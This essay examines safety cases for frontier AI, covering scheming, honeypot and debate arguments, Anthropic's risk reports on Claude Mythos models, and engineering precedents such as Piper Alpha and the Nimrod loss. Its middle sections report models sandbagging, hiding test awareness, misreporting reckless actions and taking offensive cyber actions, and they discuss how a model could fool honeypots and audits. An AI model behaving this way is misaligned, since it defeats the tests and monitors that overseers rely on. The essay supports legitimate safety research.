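*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as a model covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A model that pursued such goals openly would be misaligned but not scheming, and its developers could notice and correct it. The definition includes goals that a model picks up during use, whereas earlier authors mostly used "scheming" to mean a strategy for getting through training.

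They break the risk into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(harm results, if it does)

Inability arguments lower the first or third factor, control arguments lower the third, and disposition arguments lower the second. Balesni and colleagues think that evidence about the second factor is too immature to be the main basis of a safety case, and would use it only to support a case based mainly on inability or control.

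Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It doesn't imply bad intent, since a model may recognise a test and still act as it would in ordinary use. But recognising a test can change how a model behaves, so the developer of a model with this ability needs a further reason to believe that test results represent ordinary use.

### A case built on tests

The disposition argument that Balesni and colleagues work out most fully relies on honeypots. These are test scenarios that offer a model an apparent chance to do something forbidden, such as reducing the oversight of its own work. If the model declines every time, the developer argues that it has no hidden goals. This takes four premises:

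1. The honeypots would tempt a model with hidden goals, and they resemble the situations it will meet in use.
2. The model does not decline merely in order to look aligned.
3. Real use will not push the model towards scheming harder than the honeypots did.
4. Nobody will change the model afterwards, for instance by training it further.

Nobody can yet establish the second premise, which concerns why the model behaved as it did. More and better honeypots would strengthen only the first, because they record only behaviour. Developers could monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of pretence, provided it can't scheme without writing its plans down legibly. Otherwise they would need probes, simple classifiers that look for such signs in the model's internal activity. In 2024 nobody had validated probes for this purpose.

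Showing that the model can't recognise honeypots would help, but it would not be enough. A model might take a scenario for real and still judge the opportunity too risky. It might also misbehave so rarely that a test would probably miss it. If it misbehaved once in 10,000 opportunities, a test with 1,000 honeypots would have about a 90 percent chance of catching nothing (0.9999<sup>1000</sup>), while a million similar opportunities in real use would produce about 100 bad actions.

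In the worked example, an AI company wants to use an agent to prepare training data for other models. The agent acts safely and honestly in 99.9 percent of 1,000 honeypots, and probes find no sign that it is pretending. The company then claims in its safety case that the rate of misaligned behaviour is at most 0.1 percent. But 0.1 percent is only the observed rate, and one failure in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 percent. The example also leaves the one failure unexplained. The honeypots are supposed to reveal a scheming model, and that failure could be a sign of one, so the developer should investigate it before treating the result as reassuring.

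Goemans and colleagues cite another early attempt, Anthropic's 2024 *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, which looked ahead to the level of protection above ASL-3.

### A case built on training

Researchers at AISI instead use theory about how a model was trained as their main evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset.

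The developer trains the agent through debate. One copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A human judge, or a model imitating one, rules only on a small final question, and the result determines both copies' rewards. The aim is that a dishonest (incorrect) answer never earns more than an honest (correct) one, so that people can train a model whose full answers they couldn't check.

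The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both players close to their best possible play.
2. Players at that level give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim depends on a premise that nobody can yet establish. Training reinforces only what a model tries, so a model could keep a strategy out of its future behaviour by never trying it. The developer therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up rewards it could have earned. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a robust one and call this a major gap. They are still hopeful, because whether a model is passing up reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming. But a similar obstacle blocks the honeypot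 case, where the developer also has to know that the model isn't holding back on purpose.

The second claim also has weak support. It requires that human judges not make systematic mistakes, because training would reward answers that exploit them. Buhl and colleagues expect meeting this requirement to be among the hardest parts of the case. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when the judges knew about as much as the debaters.

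The fourth claim depends on errors not clustering. In an invented example, a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1 percent, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But a scheming model could concentrate its errors in one run. The same average rate allows 100 errors over 100 runs, and sabotage needs only ten of them in a single run. Retraining during the run is meant to prevent this, so it has to correct the model before the tenth bad action. For the same reason, the sketch covers only low-stakes settings, in which the few decisions made between two rounds of retraining can't do much damage.

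Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases about alignment tend to justify a finished system at deployment and are seldom used to reduce hazards throughout its life. This criticism is fair for the honeypot case but applies less to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the model and keep training it. However, Buhl and colleagues themselves say that the sketch's argument is not strong with current techniques.

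### Anthropic's argument for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) combines a disposition argument about a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, with an argument from monitoring and security. It considers six ways the model might use its access inside an organisation to make later catastrophes more likely, including sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models.

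Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk was higher because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision, so its rare failures could do more damage.

The company has "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six pathways. It also rates how much the model's probable lack of bad intent contributes to safety for each pathway. The rating is "moderate" for five and "weak" for the sixth, in which the model runs a copy of itself inside the company without the usual safeguards.

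If tests find no hidden goals, the model may have none, it may have concealed them, or the tests may not have triggered them. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to have concealed any because it did badly on tests of keeping secrets and of reasoning without writing its reasoning down. Here the disposition argument depends on an inability argument, which fails if the model was sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) on those tests.

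Anthropic accepts that it cannot rule this out, but replies that scores on the main secrecy tests changed plausibly from one model to the next, and that faking such a pattern would take more skill than the model seems to have. The reply is reasonable, but some results fit it less well. Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on two other tests of covert ability. In a test of AI research skill, it once deliberately submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious. The case for monitoring also assumes that the model is bad at concealment, so if that assumption is wrong, both halves of the argument are weaker.

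The direct evidence about behaviour comes from tests and from use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In fewer than 1 in 500,000 of its responses, it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, from before some of the most effective changes to its training. Staff use, not the tests, revealed the most worrying behaviour in the early trials, and Anthropic had not known how risky the model was when it first gave staff access. This is evidence that the tests missed something important and that trial use can catch problems that tests miss.

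### Tests that the model recognises

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Researchers found this using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

To check whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic used similar tools to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test, then ran the tests again. The model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has shown the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test,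 and that it did not use the method in its most realistic tests.

For this reason Anthropic relies most on monitored use by its staff, which involves no test for the model to detect. However, staff use is less varied than deliberate testing and may not include the unusual situations in which a problem would appear.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of bad intent. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model's reasoning text is a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. It argues only that a model can't do long step-by-step thinking about a subject without the subject showing up in the text. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. That suggests the wording carried no hidden meaning,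 at least in mathematics.

The narrower claim has weaknesses too. Because of a technical error, the reward software had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of one kind of training episode. Training may therefore have favoured reasoning that looked good, and Anthropic does not know how much difference this made. On a test of completing a secret task undetected, the success rate with long reasoning rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 percent. Some harmful behaviour also needs little thought. For example, a model could do slightly poor work on safety research without reasoning about it in writing.

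A later case shows that a model's written reasoning can be hard to interpret. Anthropic examined cybersecurity exercises in which its models took offensive actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, which, if sincere, would make its actions a mistake. But there was clear evidence that the setting was real, and the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions.

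The company judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve their exercises. The case shows that a model can do harm while pursuing an assigned goal, though it does not show a hidden long-term goal. In its June system card, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low". The summary first said "low", which the company later corrected as an error.

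### Auditing exercises with flawed models

The most direct way to test whether an assessment would catch a misaligned model is to build misaligned models and assess them. Anthropic describes several such tests, which used parts of the process it applied to Mythos Preview.

| Deliberately flawed models | Result |
|---|---|
| One version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which its builders worked hard to make difficult to catch | Human investigators found the flaw |
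| Ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, with odd behaviours written into their instructions | An automated audit found seven |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, made subtly misaligned by realistic training | The automated audit rated all four worse than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | A person working with an automated auditor found all three and flagged neither of two harmless models |
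| One recent model, whose harmful behaviour appears only in conditions that the audit did not reproduce | The audit missed it |

Counting each model once, the auditors caught the flaw in 15 of 19, or 79 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 54 to 94 percent, but it assumes that the 19 flaws are a random sample of those a real model might have, which they are not. The builders chose or trained the flaw to be hard to find in only the first and last exercises, and the auditors caught one of those two. Most of the models were also much less capable than Mythos Preview.

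Anthropic points out that its monitoring did detect the last model's harmful behaviour, and that its checks on training data flagged the data used to create it. Those are good reasons to think the company would have caught this flaw somehow, but they do not make the audit itself more reliable.

### How much a clean result is worth

Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Alexa Pan published an analysis of the risk update in July 2026. She largely accepts the update's conclusion but finds weak support for the claimed reliability of the assessment. These two judgements are compatible.

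Let p be the probability, before the assessment, that a model is misaligned. Let s be the share of misaligned models that the assessment catches, and f the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model with a clean result is misaligned is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that p is 10 percent and f is 5 percent, and imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 900 sound ones, 855 pass. If the assessment catches 60 percent of the 100 misaligned models, the other 40 also pass, so 40 of the 895 models that pass are misaligned, or about 4.5 percent. If it catches 95 percent, 5 of the 860 that pass are misaligned, or about 0.6 percent. A model that passes is therefore nearly eight times as likely to be misaligned in the first case as in the second. A developer can't tell from the auditing exercises which case applies, because their interval for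 the detection rate runs from below 60 percent to almost 95 percent.

The starting probability matters just as much. If p is 1 percent, even the weaker assessment lowers it to about 0.4 percent. A reader who thinks that current training rarely produces scheming models can therefore accept that the risk is low without trusting the assessment much. Anthropic partly argues this way, based on its experience with earlier models, but it gives that experience less weight than before because Mythos Preview is much more capable.

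An average detection rate also hides which kinds of misaligned models pass. Suppose the assessment catches half of the 100 misaligned models 95 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. On average, 2.5 models from the first half and 45 from the second will pass. About 5 percent of all the models that pass are then misaligned, and about 95 percent of those are the kind the assessment rarely catches.

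The danger from a misaligned model that passes an audit depends on how it misbehaves. Anthropic expects audits to be worst at finding models that misbehave only in narrow, rare circumstances. It thinks these are less dangerous than models with consistent bad goals, because the rare circumstances may never coincide with a chance to do serious harm. But a model with consistent bad goals would also be hard to catch if it were skilled at hiding them. The claim that no such model passes depends on the secrecy tests, whose results a skilled enough model could have faked.

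## How much confidence a safety case deserves

Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low", but had only "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt the harms the company considered. Readers of any safety case need to know both how much risk the developer claims there is and how confident they should be in the argument for that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose predictions of sunshine come true 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent measures the forecaster's reliability and is not part of the forecast.

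Confidence can matter far more than the claimed risk. Suppose the developer of M, the model in the running example, argues that its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million. A reviewer is 95 percent confident in the argument, and thinks that if it is wrong the chance is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/200,000

The total risk is about fifty times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer claimed a risk ten times smaller, the total would barely change, but raising the reviewer's confidence in the argument to 99.5 percent would cut it by a factor of more than eight.

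### Doubts about a claim and doubts about a warrant

A defeater rebuts a claim if it gives a reason to think the claim false. It undercuts a warrant if it shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. Barrett and colleagues also list defeaters that give a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a miscount of the results. The table gives four invented defeaters for the claim that M gives novices no meaningful uplift.

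| Defeater | What it attacks | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| In a second trial, novices with M succeeded twice as often as novices with the internet alone | Rebuts the claim | Find out why the trials disagree, and add safeguards if the second is right |
| A new free tool lets M watch a user's work through a camera, and novices with both succeed 1.8 times as often | Rebuts the claim for the coming year | Block the tool, or withdraw the claim |
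| The trial supplied tested materials, but real attempts usually fail because of bad ones | Undercuts the warrant that the exercises demand the same skills | Add an exercise with faulty materials |
| M recognised the exercises as a test and gave worse advice than it could have | Undercuts the warrant that the trial drew out M's full ability | Train M on examples of good advice and repeat the trial |

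The camera tool is a reason to think M is dangerous. The doubt about materials only removes a reason to think M is safe, so the developer needs better evidence before it knows whether M itself has to change. The burden of proof is on the developer, so it can't dismiss that doubt just because nobody has shown any uplift.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for handling defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. While a doubt is open, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree. If the doubt proves right, the developer must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a residual risk small enough to tolerate. If the doubt proves wrong, the developer records why, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see the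 answer. For instance, the developer of M might find that a third of the trial's materials had spoiled, and that novices with M were no better at noticing this than the others.

### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

In 2015 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University described eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as its supporters rule out reasons to doubt it. In Bloomfield and colleagues' version, the developer starts with "M gives novices meaningful uplift", the opposite of the top claim, then lists every way it could be true and refutes each one.

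Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to what it was before anyone raised the doubt. The answer depends on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent sure that M gives no meaningful uplift. The other 10 points are 2 for each of the four defeaters in the table and 2 for unlisted problems, and no two of these are true together. If the developer refutes all four defeaters, the reviewer's confidence rises to 90/92, or about 98 percent. If the four defeaters had made up only 2 points in total and unlisted problems 8, it would rise to 90/98, or about 92 percent. A reviewer who had never thought of spoiled materials would lose confidence on hearing of the problem and only regain that confidence when the developer refuted it.

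Eliminative argumentation therefore works best when people know most of the ways a system can fail. Engineers can draw on a long record of failures for bridges and aircraft, but for frontier models the share of possible failures that nobody has listed is probably large. A checklist can help with faults in the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues propose one that warns developers against using "uplift" in a stricter sense in the top-level claim than in the sub-claims, since a model could then satisfy every sub-claim and still fail the top-level one.

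### What Assurance 2.0 asks of each step

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of computer systems, set out a stricter way of writing safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen ordinary cases work poorly for systems that rely on machine learning, such as self-driving vehicles. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how to judge a case written this way. It should be "indefeasible", meaning its authors have looked for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the authors have identified them and judged that they don't matter.

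Every step in the argument must do one of five things: make a vague claim precise, split a claim into parts, substitute one claim for another, calculate a value or bring in evidence. Except in steps that bring in evidence, the lower claims must entail the claim above them. If this holds only under some condition, such as that a list of hazards is complete, the developer must state the condition as a side-claim. The developer must also write down why anyone should accept the step. Bloomfield and Rushby reject reasoning steps in which the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the upper one, because they think such a step is either a fallacy or missing a claim.

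They reject steps like the one from M's exercises to real laboratory work. To repair it, the developer would add the side-claim "a model that doesn't help novices with these exercises doesn't help them with the real work". The conclusion would then follow, but it would be no more certain than before, because all the uncertainty would now be in the side-claim. A reviewer could, however, see exactly which sentence to challenge.

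A safety case normally uses evidence in two stages. The first establishes what the developer measured, such as the success rates in the trial, and the second connects the measurement to a useful claim, such as one about M's effect on novices. The developer also has to ask how much the evidence changed confidence in the claim. If specialists were 90 percent sure of a claim before the trial and 92 percent sure afterwards, the claim looks well supported, but the trial added only 2 percentage points. A different kind of evidence would usually add more than repeating the trial.

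Barrett and colleagues find that the method leaves the hardest judgements to its users, who must decide how much evidence is enough and how to assess the risk from the doubts that remain. These judgements are especially difficult for unforeseen kinds of attack, because nobody can estimate the harm from failing to detect an attack they can't describe.

### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose M's safety case depends on ten sub-claims all being true, and a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. If they are either all true or all false, perhaps because they depend on the same trial, the chance is 95 percent. If no two can be false at once, the chances of error add up, and the chance that all ten are true is 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50 percent. Both engineers and courts have made mistakes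 by treating linked events as independent.

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways of combining such figures. The product method multiplies them, which gives 60 percent here. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 percent. This gives 50 percent, the lowest confidence possible however the doubts depend on one another. The doubts add up exactly only when they are mutually exclusive. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this happens when they are independent.

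They tried both methods on the part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template that deals with novel attacks. In their expanded version, the developer claims it could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The argument needs seven probabilities, three for the evidence and four for side-claims. With illustrative values between 60 and 90 percent, the product method gives 17 percent confidence, while the other method gives zero because the doubts add up to at least 100 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, the developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven. By the same arithmetic, a case with a hundred parts would need 99.95 percent in each.

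Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially when predicting, for example, whether executives would shut down a profitable product. But the totals are less damning than they look, for two reasons.

- They give the chance that every part of the argument holds, and the top claim can be true even if a part fails. If the reviewer with 60 percent confidence in M's case would still think M 70 percent likely to be harmless without it, the overall figure is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 percent.
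- They assume a single line of argument. Two separate arguments for the same claim, each 80 percent likely to hold, give 96 percent if they fail independently.

More seriously, the methods penalise thoroughness. A developer who states an assumption that a rival left unstated adds another doubt and gets a lower score. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result upwards to compensate, but the final number then depends on the assessor's judgement.

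The starting figures are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, play a panel of various experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. For seven of the eight defeaters in the cyber template, the panel put the probability that the doubt was justified at between 62 and 73 percent. It gave 19 percent to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get past the training meant to reveal its abilities. Ten runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. But copies of one model are prone to the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel was better calibrated than a human forecasting site on 100 general questions, but this may not carry over to safety cases. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from models.

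In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the main proposals for quantifying confidence. They found that proponents usually illustrated their techniques with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases, and that some techniques could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method is cautious and applies only to cases that have already passed a check of their logic, but they accept that its absolute figures mean little. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had an unfavourable view of quantitative methods and only one had a favourable view.

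The numbers are more useful for comparing options. In the seven-day example, refuting a doubt about detection raises confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while refuting one about the shutdown raises it only to 20 percent. This is a reason to investigate detection first, and it can hold even if the starting figures are far off. Barrett and colleagues also propose a formula for ranking doubts, but it adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the effect of refuting it. The effects are so much smaller than the probabilities that they hardly influence the ranking.

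### What testing alone cannot establish

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing alone can't establish that software will almost never fail, so it can't replace the argument in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby give the calculation for airliners, in which catastrophic failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

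The rule of three gives a similar answer for AI. A developer would need about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that M's chance of causing one is less than one in ten million per year.

Aviation authorities still certify aircraft because they have good reason to trust the software before the tests begin. Suppose an authority is already 95 percent sure that a system has no critical fault. After n hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another 10n hours without failing is at least 96 percent, no matter how often a fault would cause failures. If the authority starts out only 50 percent sure, the minimum is about 60 percent. Most of the assurance comes from the earlier confidence, and the tests add a little. The authority can also start with a few aircraft for a few months and use their record to support the next stage,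 so it doesn't need assurance for the fleet's whole life on the first day.

Two sources of assurance, understanding a system and releasing it gradually, are hard to apply to frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are, and nobody has that understanding of a frontier model. Gradual release helps only if problems appear early and do limited damage, but a frontier model's first recorded failure could be catastrophic.

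### Looking for reasons to believe

Since testing can't settle the matter, much depends on the honesty and care of the people who write the argument. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people whom a company asks to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Barrett and colleagues share this worry.

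As a remedy, they propose that the team that wrote the case attack it first, followed by colleagues who had no part in it, and then outsiders. They compare this to a trial in which the biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

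The comparison with a trial assumes the two sides are roughly equal. Opposing lawyers can often force each other to hand over documents, but a reviewer of M may see only what the developer chooses to share. Even a determined reviewer may therefore fail to correct for bias in the developer's choice of evidence.

Ryan Greenblatt makes a broader objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He expects writing safety cases to harm researchers' thinking, because their task would be to argue that a model is safe. The pressure to argue this would be worse because a company that couldn't make a good case would very probably go ahead anyway and want the document to make the company look as good as possible. He also doubts that companies will write serious cases about the risks that worry him most.

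Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. Each report would collect all the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that the company can't rule out. It would not need a conclusion about the level of risk. Ideally, outsiders with no financial interest in the company would write it while working inside the company with the same access as employees.

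Greenblatt considers the objection that asking for risk reports instead of safety cases lets developers off too lightly. Companies can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it, so a finding that "there's no compelling evidence for risks" may mean very little, yet it sounds like permission to proceed, while a company's inability to argue for safety sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but predicts that requiring safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults wouldn't stop developers. He accepts that a risk report could include a safety case along with criticism of it.

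The dispute is therefore mainly about how companies and governments would behave. Greenblatt's objection is much weaker where a regulator can block a release, because a failed safety case then has consequences. His prediction is more plausible when the company decides for itself. Renaming the document doesn't remove the incentive either. Anthropic's risk reports conclude that risks are "low" or "very low", and its own staff write them, so they are still largely a developer's arguments about its own models.

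Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, which only justify a finished model instead of helping engineers improve the design. They warn of "paper safety", a phrase associated with the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, for documents used only to approve what an organisation has already decided to do. A safety case can therefore be more than an exercise in persuasion, but Greenblatt's point about incentives still stands, because a company in a hurry may prefer a badly done one.

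### Writing the opposing case

Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers should read a safety case alongside a risk case, an opposing argument that the system is dangerous. Defeaters challenge steps in the developer's argument, but someone writing a risk case starts afresh and can describe a route to harm that the developer never mentioned. For M, they might argue that several novices working together would divide the tasks and share M's advice, which the trial didn't test because its participants worked alone.

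Feakins and colleagues object that authorities in other industries, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This history should make AI developers cautious, but it doesn't settle whether to use both. Feakins and colleagues give no reasons for the rejection, and a regulator could sensibly refuse to give up safety cases but still see value in adding risk cases.

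Replacing safety cases with risk cases would shift the burden of proof, because someone would have to prove an AI system dangerous before anyone could stop its release. Using risk cases alongside safety cases keeps the burden on the developer.

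## Engineering: cases that failed, and cases kept up over a system's life

An accident led Britain to require offshore oil and gas operators, since the early 1990s, to argue to a regulator that their operations are safe. The regulator can stop an operator whose safety case is inadequate.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had taken a safety valve off a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift didn't know this, and when another pump stopped, they started the one without its valve. Fuel leaked out and caught fire. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending fuel into pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, and this fed the fire.

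Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that the permit system through which one shift was meant to learn of another's repairs had broken down, and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal the breakdown. He made 106 recommendations. The central one was to require the operator of every installation to submit a safety case to the regulator. He also wanted safety regulation to move from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive. The government agreed, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992.

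Under these rules and their successors, an operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and has reduced the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The regulator assesses the case and decides whether to accept it. Running a platform without an accepted case is an offence, and departing from the procedures in the case generally is too. Inspectors go offshore to compare the case with what people do there. The operator must resubmit the case before any major change, review it at least every five years, and revise it before dismantling the platform. Acceptance doesn't certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains legally responsible for it.

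### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel, most likely from an overflow during the refuelling, had reached a very hot duct in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't get to that area, which had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed 18 months before the aircraft was lost. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the loss. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

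BAE Systems, the aerospace company that carried out the first two phases of the work, had listed the danger as hazard H73 but never assessed it properly, and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40 percent of all the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

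The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third phase itself. It had not read BAE's reports carefully, and classed H73 as "Tolerable". The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave added that QinetiQ did so during a PowerPoint session. The whole exercise took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books.

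The people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that even a clean record of that length, taken alone, gives only about a 50 percent chance of another 30 years without a catastrophe.

The aircraft had also changed. Its permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so the aircraft had a service record of only about 12 years in its final form when work on the safety case began. The air force used it more heavily from the late 1990s. There had been warnings too, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

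Outsourcing made matters worse. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found this common across the armed forces. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have visited, partly to justify their invoices. But moving the work in-house would not have been enough without someone to question its conclusions, because BAE was a successor to the companies that designed the Nimrod, and the ministry's own team called H73 tolerable.

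The reviewers were the last safeguard. Three organisations were supposed to examine the hazards, but the ministry and QinetiQ relied on BAE, so the three together gave little more protection than one careless check. QinetiQ was independent in the sense that it had not written the reports, but its independence was of no use because it didn't read them.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, making them much shorter, and bringing them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks, and an independent authority would oversee airworthiness. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the name didn't imply the aircraft was safe. (AI researchers use the term differently, for an opposing argument that the system is dangerous.) The new name didn't last.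 The Military Aviation Authority, created after the review, still publishes a manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, with a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

Some of those pitfalls concern the notation. Tim Kelly of the University of York, a leading figure in the development of GSN, warned in 2008 about charts that pair the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" with a pointer to a separate log in which the position is less clear. A reader who looks only at the chart will miss a hazard like H73. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid also advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to say where work remains. Haddon-Cave endorsed this advice.

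### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has good evidence of whether safety cases reduce accidents, or by how much. No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has struck a platform in British waters since the 1992 regulations, but Piper Alpha was the only one in the 25 years of British offshore production before them. If one in 25 years was the true rate and the regulations changed nothing, the chance of 34 years without another would still be about 26 percent (e<sup>−34/25</sup>).

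Even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because Cullen's other recommendations took effect in the same years. They included changes to equipment, emergency procedures and the regulator. A fair test would compare similar installations with and without safety cases, and no government has been willing to run one. Less serious events, such as gas leaks, happen often enough to show trends, but those trends are hard to attribute for the same reason.

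Britain's railways already had safety cases when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killing 31 people. Cullen, who had led the inquiry that recommended safety cases for oil platforms a decade earlier, also led this one. He heard evidence that railway companies relied on outside consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. One former inspector told him that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

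Defenders can reply that these were bad safety cases, and for the Nimrod that is convincing, because the fatal hazard was on the case's own list. But if every case that precedes an accident counts as badly done, no accident could ever be evidence against the method. A regulator needs to know what safety cases achieve when ordinary organisations write them under ordinary pressure.

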